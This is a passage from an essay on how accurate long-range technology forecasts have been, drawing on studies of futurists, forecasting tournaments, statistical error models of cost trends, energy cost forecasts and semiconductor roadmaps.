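People remember brilliant and ridiculous predictions better than ordinary ones, so anyone arguing about long-range forecasting can find examples that support their view. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this problem by choosing people who were famous for something other than their predictions. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. For Karnofsky, the research firm Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and scored the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

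| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if all ambiguous cases failed or all succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35 to 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40 to 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28 to 39% |

Karnofsky considers this a respectable record for writers who made little effort to be accurate. Some of the predictions were detailed and hard to make at the time. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, that a crewed expedition would be in planning, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected vehicles to float a foot or two above the ground.

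The sample provides little evidence about how accuracy changes with how far ahead a forecast looks. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 18 of the 389 predictions that were clearly right or wrong concerned technology, had a definite date and seemed difficult to the scorers. Eleven of those 18 were correct.

Difficulty is hard to judge once the outcome is known. Clarke's hit rate was 58% on the predictions that scorers rated as difficult and 47% overall. Perhaps he was better at difficult questions, but scorers may also see a prediction that came true as more difficult than a similar one that failed. With only 24 difficult predictions, the difference could also be due to chance.

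Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but argues that they could still make interesting predictions with a fair chance of being right. Critics of futurists often combine these two points. The second matters to him because he wants to know whether forecasts of advanced AI deserve attention. A hit rate near one half is enough for that purpose, but a supplier choosing which machine to develop also needs to know which forecasts to believe.

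The predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold forecasts about computers, allow a rare comparison of one person's accuracy over ten and twenty years. In 1999 he published predictions for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers and researchers later scored both sets. Karnofsky reports that about half of the ten-year predictions were at least weakly true. Among the twenty-year predictions, false or weakly false ones outnumbered the rest by almost three to one. This decline fits the pattern in roadmaps, but the predictions for 2019 were also more ambitious, so the longer horizon may not explain all of it.

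Kurzweil's scores also depend heavily on the grader. His admirers often repeat that 86% of his predictions came true, which counts 115 correct and 12 nearly correct out of 147. A stricter grader checked a published list that one admirer had cited to support that figure and accepted only 7% of its predictions. By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, while the predictions of several other well-known futurists were too vague to score.

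The strict grader traced many of Kurzweil's failures to trends that were weaker than he believed. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year, but the actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years a year. This fits Albright's explanation of the success of computer forecasts, because people had measured the falling cost of computing, whereas Kurzweil exaggerated the pace of progress in medicine before extending it.

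Muehlhauser reviewed the existing studies of long-range forecasts and found them very hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 RAND's experts expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate forecasts had to be to count as reliable. They also forecast a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984. Armies had used such a weapon, the bazooka, since 1942, so Mullins's team assumed the experts meant something else.

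Old forecasts also rarely state a probability, so it is hard to tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated or overconfident. Almost none come with a naive forecast for comparison, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Open Philanthropy found no sign that anyone connected with the most prominent studies had ever planned to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

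These objections apply less to the semiconductor roadmaps, whose entries have numbers, dates and an obvious naive forecast. For futurists, they mean that a 45% hit rate in one study cannot be compared with a 35% hit rate in another. Karnofsky mentions two more studies, with overall accuracy of 76% and 37%, and says he cannot interpret either figure without a sense of how hard the predictions were.

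### Tournaments with fixed questions

A forecasting tournament removes several of these problems by fixing the questions, the possible answers and the scoring rule before anyone makes a forecast. From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics for probabilities on questions such as whether a government would lose its majority two elections later. The possible answers to each question covered every outcome without overlapping, so Tetlock could compare the experts with a random guesser, who would have a one-in-three chance of being right on a question with three answers.

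Most of Tetlock's questions looked 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years ahead. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" group consisted mainly of forecasts three to five years ahead. He compared these with forecasts one or two years ahead. He later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often cite this as a limit on what anyone can foresee. Open Philanthropy re-examined the scores and found that accuracy moved towards chance without reaching it, and that the two groups differed less than that phrase had suggested.

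In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues reported on the longer forecasts, scoring judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose conditions that change slowly, including which states have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Specialists beat non-specialists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster, the further ahead the forecasts looked, on the topics where specialists had shown no advantage at short range. Knowing how a process works can thus slow the decline, at least for some slow processes.

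It is easy to score well when forecasting things that rarely change. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If borders change in 5% of cases and a forecaster says 5% every time, the average score is 0.0475, which looks excellent even though the forecaster cannot tell which countries' borders are more likely to change. A test of experts on such questions needs to compare them with a forecast that always repeats the usual rate of change.

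### The same question at different distances

Comparing all short-range forecasts with all long-range ones can mislead, even when every question is precise, because the two groups may contain different mixes of easy and hard questions. Suppose forecasters answer easy questions correctly 90% of the time a year ahead and 80% of the time ten years ahead, and hard questions 60% and 50% of the time. Accuracy falls by ten percentage points for both kinds of question. But if four fifths of the one-year questions are hard and four fifths of the ten-year questions are easy, the one-year forecasts score 66% and the ten-year forecasts 74%, so accuracy appears to rise with distance.

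People choose different questions depending on how far ahead they are looking. They may ask which of two close rivals will win an election next year, or whether a long-established trend will continue until 2050. Metaculus and PredictionBook, two websites where the public makes forecasts, hold thousands of predictions that look different lengths of time ahead, but their users answer whatever questions interest them. A 2021 analysis of both sites included forecasts more than five years ahead, but Karnofsky found it hard to tell from it whether the forecasters had done well or how similar their questions were to the ones he cared about.

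The remedy is to compare forecasts of the same event by the same deadline, made at different times. Keeping the event but moving the deadline isn't enough. If a border has a 2% chance of changing each year, it has a 40% chance of changing within 25 years. A forecaster who knows both probabilities exactly would have an expected Brier score of 0.02 on the one-year question and 0.24 on the 25-year question, which is twelve times worse even though the forecaster knows just as much about each.

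The closest thing to such a comparison comes from the Good Judgment Project, a later four-year tournament of Tetlock's. Participants could revise their probabilities until a question closed, and the organisers measured accuracy by the number of days remaining. About 375 days before closing, ordinary participants did no better than chance at picking the correct outcome. The best participants, whom the project called superforecasters, were well above chance even then, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right.

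Even this comparison uses somewhat different questions at different distances. Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. A question open for three months contributes to the scores near closing but not to those at 375 days before closing, which come from a smaller set of long-running questions. Restricting the whole comparison to those long-running questions would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the change in questions.

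Open Philanthropy considers the results compatible with a fairly slow decline in superforecasters' accuracy over longer horizons. That extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover about one year. The tournament's questions also mostly concerned politics and economics, where forecasters can learn a lot from how often similar events happened before. A roadmap entry that depends on an unsolved technical problem has no comparable record.

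Successive editions of a roadmap come closer to the ideal comparison, because the committee gives a new figure for the same quantity in the same year. The ITRS forecast of 2007 clock speed got worse between the 2001 and 2003 editions, even though 2007 was closer, and the EUV forecasts improved only because the committee kept moving the date it predicted. The question stayed the same in both cases, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the results. Being nearer to the date helped only if the committee used the extra years to correct its assumptions.

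## How fast errors grow in technology trends

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large an error to expect when forecasting the cost of an improving technology. An average success rate for old forecasts of every kind is little help in estimating that error for a particular trend. They based the formula on a simple model of how costs change and tested it on 53 technologies. It uses the number of years of past data, the size of the year-to-year fluctuations in cost and the forecasting horizon.

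### Shocks and errors in the rate

The model uses the natural logarithm of cost, because a cost that falls by a constant percentage each year then follows a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by an average rate, μ, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, measures how noisy the technology is. Each shock has a lasting effect. If a factory fire raises the price of memory chips by 20%, the next year's fall in the model starts from the higher price, with no expected return to the old path. Statisticians call such a series a random walk with drift.

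Earlier work, including *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy and colleagues, 2013), instead fitted a fixed trend line, around which shocks do not accumulate. After the fire, the forecaster expects the price to return to the line the next year, apart from a new, unrelated shock. For a line fitted to 31 yearly values, the typical error fifteen years ahead is only about a tenth larger than the error one year ahead. For a random walk fitted to the same data, the fifteen-year error is almost five times the one-year error. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons, although most of their records were too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models.

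To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the yearly trend μ, then extends the latest cost at that rate. Even if the model is right, the forecast will miss, partly because of future shocks. Each year brings an independent shock with variance K², and these variances add up to h × K² over h years.

The rest of the error comes from the estimated rate. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster applies the same slightly wrong rate in every year, so after h years the error is h times as large and its variance is h² × K²/m. Future shocks don't depend on past ones, so the two variances can be added.

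The forecaster also has to estimate K, and a short record can look calm by luck. Allowing for this adds a correction at the front:

mean squared error ÷ K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The correction is 1.07 for thirty yearly changes and 2 for five. The typical error is K times the square root of the whole expression. Shocks alone would make that error grow with the square root of the horizon, doubling when the horizon quadrupled. The error in the rate grows in proportion to the horizon and contributes as much as the shocks once the horizon is as long as the data record.

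### A worked example with transistors

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor has a rate of −0.50, which means that it falls by 39% in an average year. The noise is 0.24, so in about two years out of three the fall should be between 23% and 52%.

For a forecast fifteen years ahead based on thirty yearly changes, the bracket is 15 + 225/30 = 22.5, which the correction raises to 24.2. The square root is 4.9, and multiplying by 0.24 gives an error of 1.18 in the logarithm of the cost, or a factor of 3.3. A typical error would therefore put the forecast cost at about three times the true value or a third of it. Dividing 1.18 by the rate of 0.50 gives a date error of 2.4 years.

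The table repeats this calculation for other horizons, and for a forecaster who has estimated the same rate and noise from only five changes.

| Horizon | Typical error, 30 yearly changes | Date error | Typical error, 5 yearly changes | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | factor of 1.3 | 0.5 years | factor of 1.5 | 0.7 years |
| 5 years | factor of 1.8 | 1.2 years | factor of 2.9 | 2.1 years |
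| 10 years | factor of 2.5 | 1.8 years | factor of 6.4 | 3.7 years |
| 15 years | factor of 3.3 | 2.4 years | factor of 14 | 5.3 years |

One year ahead, the forecaster with the short record can predict the cost almost as well as the one with the long record. Fifteen years ahead, the short record is nearly useless for predicting the cost, because three quarters of the expected squared error comes from error in the estimated rate of change. The average of five changes depends only on the first and last costs, since the costs in between cancel out, so one unusual year at either end can distort the whole forecast. Young trends, such as those in AI capability, have this problem.

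The 2.4-year figure at the longest horizon is close to the semiconductor roadmaps' average date error for DRAM half-pitch. However, half-pitch and transistor cost are different measures, and three roadmaps are too few to test a formula.

Noise varies widely between technologies. The next table uses Farmer and Lafond's rates and noise for three of them, again with thirty changes and a horizon of fifteen years.

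| Technology | Rate | Noise | Typical error | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 3.3 | 2.4 years |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | factor of 6.5 | 4.2 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 2.1 | 7.4 years |

Forecasts for solar modules have the smallest error in cost but the largest in years, because the modules' trend is the slowest. These forecasts are therefore more useful to a company budgeting for 2040 than to one waiting for solar power to undercut a rival.

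In the full data set, technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, and suggested that investors may be trading risk for return or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. On their fitted line, a technology with a rate of −0.50 would have noise of 0.40, and one with a rate of −0.05 would have noise of about 0.06. At fifteen years, the typical date error would be 3.9 years for the faster technology and 5.7 years for the slower one, a small difference given that their rates differ tenfold. Transistors have much less noise than the line predicts, so the date errors in the worked example are smaller than would be typical for a technology improving that fast.

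### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which forecast past years from only the data available before them. For each technology, they estimated the rate and noise from five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to twenty years ahead. They then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. They used only five changes to allow more tests, although using more would have improved the forecasts. Dividing each error by the technology's estimated noise let them pool results for products as different as beer and laser diodes.

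The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size. The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent, but in most of the records an unexpectedly good year tended to be followed by another, a pattern called autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond extended the model so that each year's change also included a fixed share of the previous year's shock. With a share of 0.63, the model's predictions matched the errors at all twenty horizons, within the range expected from chance, though they were still slightly too low at one and two years.

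That match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because they chose 0.63 to fit those same errors. Choosing one value could make the overall size of the errors match, but could do little to make their growth match over twenty horizons as well, so the growth is better evidence. Oddly, estimates of the share from individual records averaged only about 0.25, and simulations with that value produced errors too small to match the real ones. Short records make such estimates unreliable, but changes in the underlying rates may also have added to the errors, and these changes would appear in the model as autocorrelation.

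For transistors with thirty changes, autocorrelation of this size does not change the typical one-year error, but it raises the five-year error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 and the fifteen-year error from a factor of 3.3 to 4.9. The corresponding date errors become 1.6 and 3.2 years.

The hindcasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this. Only nine of the 53 technologies allowed a forecast twenty years ahead. Judging by the lengths of the records, US milk production supplied 54 of the 121 forecasts at that distance and about a fifth of all 6,391 forecasts. Milk improved by about 2% a year with very little noise, so it is an odd basis for conclusions about fast-moving industries. However, Farmer and Lafond found that their main results held when they gave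 every technology equal weight or dropped half of them at random.

Forecast errors also fell steadily as the record lengthened from four yearly changes to sixteen, roughly as the formula predicts if rates stay constant. A forecaster should therefore use all the available data instead of extending only the latest pace. The naive forecast of DRAM half-pitch from 2001 had this weakness because it extended a two-year cycle that had held only since 1995.

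Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes and the higher autocorrelation to forecast the price of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their model gives a median price of about 15 cents in 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. They estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The range is too wide to be much use for setting a budget, but the forecast did show that the price was likely to keep falling.

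### Experience curves

Time alone does not lower costs, so many analysts prefer to link cost to experience, measured by the total number of units ever produced. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, cost falls by the same percentage each time that total doubles. For solar modules, the percentage is about 23%.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived an error formula for Wright's law and tested it in the same way on 51 technologies. If production grows at a steady rate, the new formula reduces to the earlier one. In the hindcasts, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than a forecast based on time alone, even though it used the actual production figures for the years being forecast.

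The two methods perform similarly because cumulative production grows very smoothly. One bad year barely changes the total a factory has ever made. If yearly production grows by about 10% with noise of 10%, cumulative production also grows by about 10%, but its noise is only about 2%. Cumulative production therefore rises almost as steadily as time passes, and a forecaster gains little by using one instead of the other. For solar modules up to the mid-2010s, the two methods gave almost identical rates, both about −0.121 a year.

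Wright's law becomes more useful when production is about to change pace. A government that plans to subsidise solar power can use it to estimate how much the extra production will lower the price, if production causes the price to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that this causal link is not established. Low prices also lead people to buy more, which would produce the same correlation.

Forecasters who use Wright's law to predict when a technology will reach a given cost must also forecast production, and the hindcast errors don't include that uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster expects the logarithm of cumulative solar production to rise by 0.32 a year, as it had in the past, but it rises by only 0.22. After ten years, modules would cost almost 1.5 times as much as expected, even if Wright's law held exactly.

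The choice of what to count as experience adds more uncertainty. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, found that projections with the same learning rate could differ materially, depending on whether they assumed that experience in one region, or with one version of the technology, lowers costs elsewhere.

### Experts and trend models on energy costs

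Roadmap committees rely on expert judgement, so it matters whether experts forecast better than a formula. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took the ranges experts had given for future costs in structured surveys and produced their own forecasts with four models based on time or cumulative production, using data from before each forecast. They then compared both sets of forecasts with costs in 2019.

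The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by one of the research centres involved, adds that the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead, and the researchers warned against concluding that models are better in general.

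Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Because the same policies and markets affected all five, these errors are weaker evidence of a general bias than five independent errors would be. Meng and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to structural change across the energy sector. Extrapolating past costs cannot predict such a change, and the experts evidently did not anticipate enough of it either.

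The experts' larger problem was overconfidence. Their ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models'. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier reviews that found the same weakness in expert forecasts, with actual values falling outside the stated ranges too often. The direction of the error varies, though. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

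A few years can change a distant forecast, as happened with wind power. Costs fell much faster after 2015 than experts surveyed that year had expected. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 forecast costs for 2050 that were half those forecast in 2015. They treated the recent fall as permanent and expected further progress from the new level, much as in a random walk forecast.

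Large economic models performed worse than either method. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, the 2020 cost would have been almost four times the actual cost. Nine research teams had produced the projections for a comparison published in 2014, four years into the period.

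The teams used models that choose the cheapest mix of energy sources, rather than simply extending the trend. In these models, a technology that gets cheaper with use under Wright's law can take over the whole system implausibly fast. To prevent this, modellers often limited how fast solar power could grow or set a floor on its cost. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. The error formula, by contrast, could have accommodated the outcome. Given the rate and noise of solar modules, if costs fall 15% a year for a decade instead of 10%, the difference is only about one typical error. The comparison is rough because modules are only part of a solar power system.

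Way and colleagues also ran hindcasts for wind, solar, batteries and electrolysers. Most of the actual costs for wind, solar and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. Farmer co-wrote that study and Way worked on both comparisons, so much of the evidence for the trend models comes from the people who developed them.

Experts are still needed where no trend exists yet. One approach is to ask them about a technology's features that they can judge reliably, such as its design complexity, and then use the learning rates of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a test of this method on wind power and two kinds of solar power, in which the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83 to 100%.

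### Technologies and events outside the formula

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. Most of the 13 were fuels, crops and bulk chemicals, but one was nuclear power, which had become more expensive.

The test for improvement used each technology's full record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Suppose a cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten. A forecaster at the turning point would have expected the fall to continue and made a very bad forecast. But the technology would show no improvement over the full twenty years, so the test would exclude it, along with that forecast. Dropping half of the remaining technologies at random cannot reveal this bias. Its effect may be small, because few people would have expected maize or crude oil to follow Moore's law.

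A larger bias probably arose before the selection, because researchers had collected the records largely from published studies of improving products. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias. About four fifths of the original 66 were improving, whereas Way and colleagues state that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The cost of capturing carbon dioxide, for example, has not fallen in fifty years of commercial use. The formula therefore applies to technologies that are already improving and cannot predict whether a new one will improve.

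The sample is also old and narrow. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals, and only four as computer hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the oil crises raised the price of the industry's main raw material. A few more years of data might have added several large forecast errors.

Cost is also a narrower measure than capability. Farmer and Lafond used unit costs because these are comparable across technologies, but a 1970 television is a different product from a 1950 one, and price alone does not show the improvement. A falling cost per bit also does not indicate when a new method such as HAMR will be ready for sale. Way and colleagues similarly call the costs of technologies that are improving predictable, even though the particular innovations behind them are not.

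Finally, the formula assumes that the average rate stays the same. Suppose the logarithm of transistor cost had been falling by 0.50 a year, and the rate halved just after a forecast. After one year the forecast would be off by 0.25, about one typical error, and nobody could tell the change from ordinary noise. After ten years it would be off by 2.5, which is a factor of 12 in cost and almost three times the typical error for a forecast based on thirty yearly changes. A longer record does not reduce this error, and once the rate has changed, the older data make the estimated rate slower to adjust.

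Some of the 53 records contain breaks in trend, and the hindcast errors include their effects. On average, these breaks were too rare or too small to spoil the fit, but a single break can still cause an error far outside the formula's range. For example, extending the trend in processor clock speeds from 2001 to 2016 produced a very large error. If clock speeds had been as noisy as transistor costs, the formula would have put the odds of an error that large at about one in a thousand.

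Breaks can also speed up progress. A statistical test in *From Sputnik to Starship* suggests that the cost of space launches has fallen faster with experience since about 2010. In the paper's central forecast, payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year, its rate since then, and the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. The growth rate is estimated from fifteen years of data and has to hold for roughly another fifteen. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about a rate estimated over that period would contribute as much to the error by 2040 as all the shocks between now and then.

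## Why near-term entries hold and distant ones fail

In the 2001 ITRS, the half-pitch forecast was still close to the actual value after fifteen years, while the clock speed forecast was too high by a factor of five. Accumulated noise makes every forecast less accurate with distance, but it cannot explain this difference, which has to come from how the industry develops a technology, funds it and integrates it with others.

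### From laboratory to factory

New kinds of transistor take so long to develop that any due in production within about three years must already work in a laboratory. Between 2003 and 2011 chip makers made three major changes to the transistor. They stretched the silicon crystal so that electrons move through it faster (strained silicon), combined high-k insulators with metal gates, and adopted FinFETs. Intel was the first to put each into mass production.

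| Technology | Early research device | Demonstration by a large chip maker | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 1992 | 2001 | 2003 |
| High-k with metal gate | Mid-1990s | 2003 | 2007 |
| FinFET | 1989, and 1998 in its modern form | 2002 | 2011 |

*Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Irei's study of the published editions, puts the typical time from an unsolved problem to mass production at 12 to 15 years. That is nearly the whole span of a roadmap, so the contributors could usually name the candidates long before anyone needed them. According to Frazzoli, the ITRS predicted all three changes as early as 1998 (*Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE*, 2020).

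Predicting when a demonstrated technology would reach production was harder. Chip makers took two years to get from demonstration to production with strained silicon, four with high-k dielectrics and nine with FinFETs. A forecaster in 2002 could safely rule out near-term production of any transistor that nobody had built, but could not tell from Intel's demonstration that FinFETs were still nine years away. HAMR disk drives took even longer, twelve years from prototype to product. The development pipeline therefore explains why few technologies arrive much sooner than a near-term forecast, but not why they arrive on time.

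### Money already spent

Near dates also hold because companies have already invested in meeting them. *The coordination of investment in systems of complementary assets* (Miller and O'Leary, 2002) examines investment decisions inside Intel from 1996 to 2000. Designing a microprocessor took the company four years or more. Once engineers had started to lay out the circuits for one manufacturing process, switching to another could waste a hundred engineer-years of work. Intel also told software companies about new features up to two years before launch so that programs would be ready too.

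Missing a date by even a few months was expensive. Miller and O'Leary worked out what would have happened if Intel's 0.25-micron process had arrived three months after the Pentium II processor designed for it. On the older process, each wafer would have yielded 58 good chips instead of 120, and making 20 million chips would have cost an extra $480 million, nearly 6% of Intel's operating income for 1998. A company facing such a loss has good reason to move engineers or pay for extra equipment to keep a near date, but little reason to do so for a date ten years away.

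Spending did not always keep development on schedule. Intel had planned to introduce 300 mm wafers together with its 0.18-micron process, but in October 1997 it postponed the wafers by a generation. "We have outrun the availability of equipment," one manager explained. The 1994 roadmap had listed both for 2001. Intel brought the process forward to 1999, while the wafers arrived around 2001, as forecast, too late for the chips Intel had planned to make on them. Intel postponed one of those chips, a large processor called Merced that had been due in 1998 or early 1999, partly because the wafers would not be ready.

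### Entries that describe the present

Frequent revision makes near-term entries look better than they are, because the first column of a new edition mostly describes what companies are already doing. Irei collected the DRAM cell areas given in successive editions. The table shows two of the forecast years.

| Edition | Cell area in 2013 (square microns) | Cell area in 2017 (square microns) |
|---|---|---|
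| 2001 | 0.0041 | |
| 2003 | 0.0061 | 0.0025 |
| 2005 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 |
| 2007 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 |
| 2009 | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
| 2011 | 0.0031 | 0.0013 |
| 2013 | 0.0047 | 0.0016 |
| 2017 | | 0.0027 |

The last value in each column comes from an edition published in the year it refers to, so it is hardly a forecast. It is also the roadmap's own figure, not an independent measurement. Compared with that last value, the forecast for 2013 made twelve years earlier was 13% too low, and the one made two years earlier was 33% too low. For 2017, the oldest forecast was again the closest.

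A design change that never came explains most of this. The 2009, 2011 and 2013 editions each contain a single year in which the cell area falls by about 45%. Ordinary shrinkage accounts for part of the fall, and the rest matches a reduction of the cell from six to four times the half-pitch squared. The 2009 edition put the fall in 2011, the 2011 edition put it in 2013, and the 2013 edition put it in 2016. Each revision corrected the starting point but again placed the design change two or three years ahead.

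### How a shared date brings investment

Miller and O'Leary describe how the 1994 roadmap turned a forecast into a plan. Delegates from the 13 companies in SEMATECH first extrapolated the historical trend to five future dates. Working groups then compared what each date required with the state of research, so that suppliers knew which methods looked promising. Finally, each company decided whether to match its spending to the dates.

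Chipmakers invested in technologies according to the dates the roadmap set for them. Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola bought a joint stake in Silicon Valley Group, a small maker of lithography machines, to make sure that enough machines of its new model would be ready. From 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola put $250 million into EUV research at three US government laboratories. Spencer and Seidel add that the US government used the roadmap to help set its funding priorities, and that SEMATECH organised its programmes around the roadmap's list of technologies.

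A public date helps because no supplier wants to be ready alone. If a company expects everyone else to be ready in 2001, it can aim for 2001 too, which helps make the expectation true. One of Intel's lithography managers called Moore's law "a self-fulfilling prophecy" for this reason. He also thought investment would change as soon as the industry left the trend, so the same mechanism could make a slowdown worse.

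Coordination cannot replace an invention that has not yet been made. The EUV programme had money, a shared timetable and the support of the largest chip makers, but its machines still came twelve years after the earliest date in the 2001 timetable. Coordination also does not explain why DRAM makers were early, since a supplier who only wants to be ready when everyone else is should arrive on the date.

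### Competition to beat the date

Companies had more reason to beat a roadmap date when others in the industry also believed it. The 2003 edition of the ITRS reports that companies often treated the values in its tables as targets to reach ahead of schedule in order to lead the industry, which quickly made many parts of the roadmap obsolete.

Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, explains why such a race is hard to stop. Developing a new node every two years is expensive, and people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace to improve profits, but these calls mostly went unanswered. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers, and if its rivals slow down too, it gains no advantage over them. ICLE, a US policy think tank, likewise argues that a chip maker that falls one generation behind can lose customers for years.

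Intel chose the faster pace deliberately. In 1994 its executives calculated whether introducing a new process every two years would be profitable, given that each process and product would become obsolete sooner. They concluded that it probably would, and persuaded the other SEMATECH members and the suppliers to adopt two-year steps for a few nodes in the 1997 roadmap.

Competition can thus bias forecasts toward being too slow, which random error alone would not do. But competition speeds up progress only where a technical way forward exists. Processor makers competed on clock speed at least as fiercely as on feature size, and heat stopped all of them at about the same time.

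### Did roadmaps cause the progress or record it?

Flamm makes the strongest case that a roadmap changed the pace of progress. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to cut the time between nodes from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three years, but the 250 nm node arrived a year early, and later nodes followed at two-year intervals. Flamm was not a neutral observer, because he had helped shape policy towards the consortium as a US official.

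His example of 250 nm depends on dating that node to 1997. By the DRAM makers' dates, it came in 1998, on schedule, and the step to 180 nm was the first fast one. That step came after the 1997 roadmap had adopted the two-year pace. This timing is consistent with the roadmap causing the change, but also with the committee recording a decision to speed up that Intel and its competitors had already made.

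Even if the roadmap caused all of the shortening in the interval between nodes, its economic effect would have been moderate. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by about 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Flamm attributes roughly half of the late-1990s fall to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter interval, which is about 8 to 17% of the total fall. Flamm notes that this leaves out speed improvements from smaller transistors, so the true share may be higher.

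Other evidence points to a smaller role. Companies had planned around Moore's law long before 1992, because they expected their competitors to do the same. Moore himself came to see it as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven takes this remark to describe a self-fulfilling prophecy. But part of the law's accuracy came from revisions to it. Mollick (2006) shows that Moore changed the predicted doubling time from one year in 1965 to two years in 1975, and that memory chips replaced chips in general as the usual measure.

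Attempts to measure the consortium's effect have been inconclusive. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) cites Irwin and Klenow's analysis of semiconductor companies' research budgets from 1971 to 1993, which found that membership had only a small effect on research spending relative to sales. However, the data end before the industry sped up, and a company can coordinate its research better without changing what it spends. Irei thinks cause and effect are hard to demonstrate because the committees did none of the research themselves. *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (Schaller, 2001) treats the roadmap as one important part of a wider industrial arrangement.

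The published dates did not control the pace, since DRAM makers kept to two-year steps until 2004 even though successive editions of the roadmap forecast a return to three-year steps. Most likely, the roadmap helped suppliers prepare for a faster pace, and competition determined how much companies took advantage of it.

### Many parts that must all be ready

Distant entries often depend on several inventions at once. Miller and O'Leary quote the 1994 roadmap's warning that "all the technology elements need to be in place" before the industry can move to a new generation. If a generation needs ten new parts, and each independently has a 95% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten will be ready is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 80% each, it drops to about 11%, so a committee can be right about most of the parts and still usually be wrong about when the generation will arrive.

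A technology that needs several parts tends to arrive late, even when the forecast for each part is unbiased, because it has to wait for the last one. If each part's date error has a standard deviation of one year and early and late arrivals are equally likely, the last of ten independent parts will arrive about a year and a half late on average.

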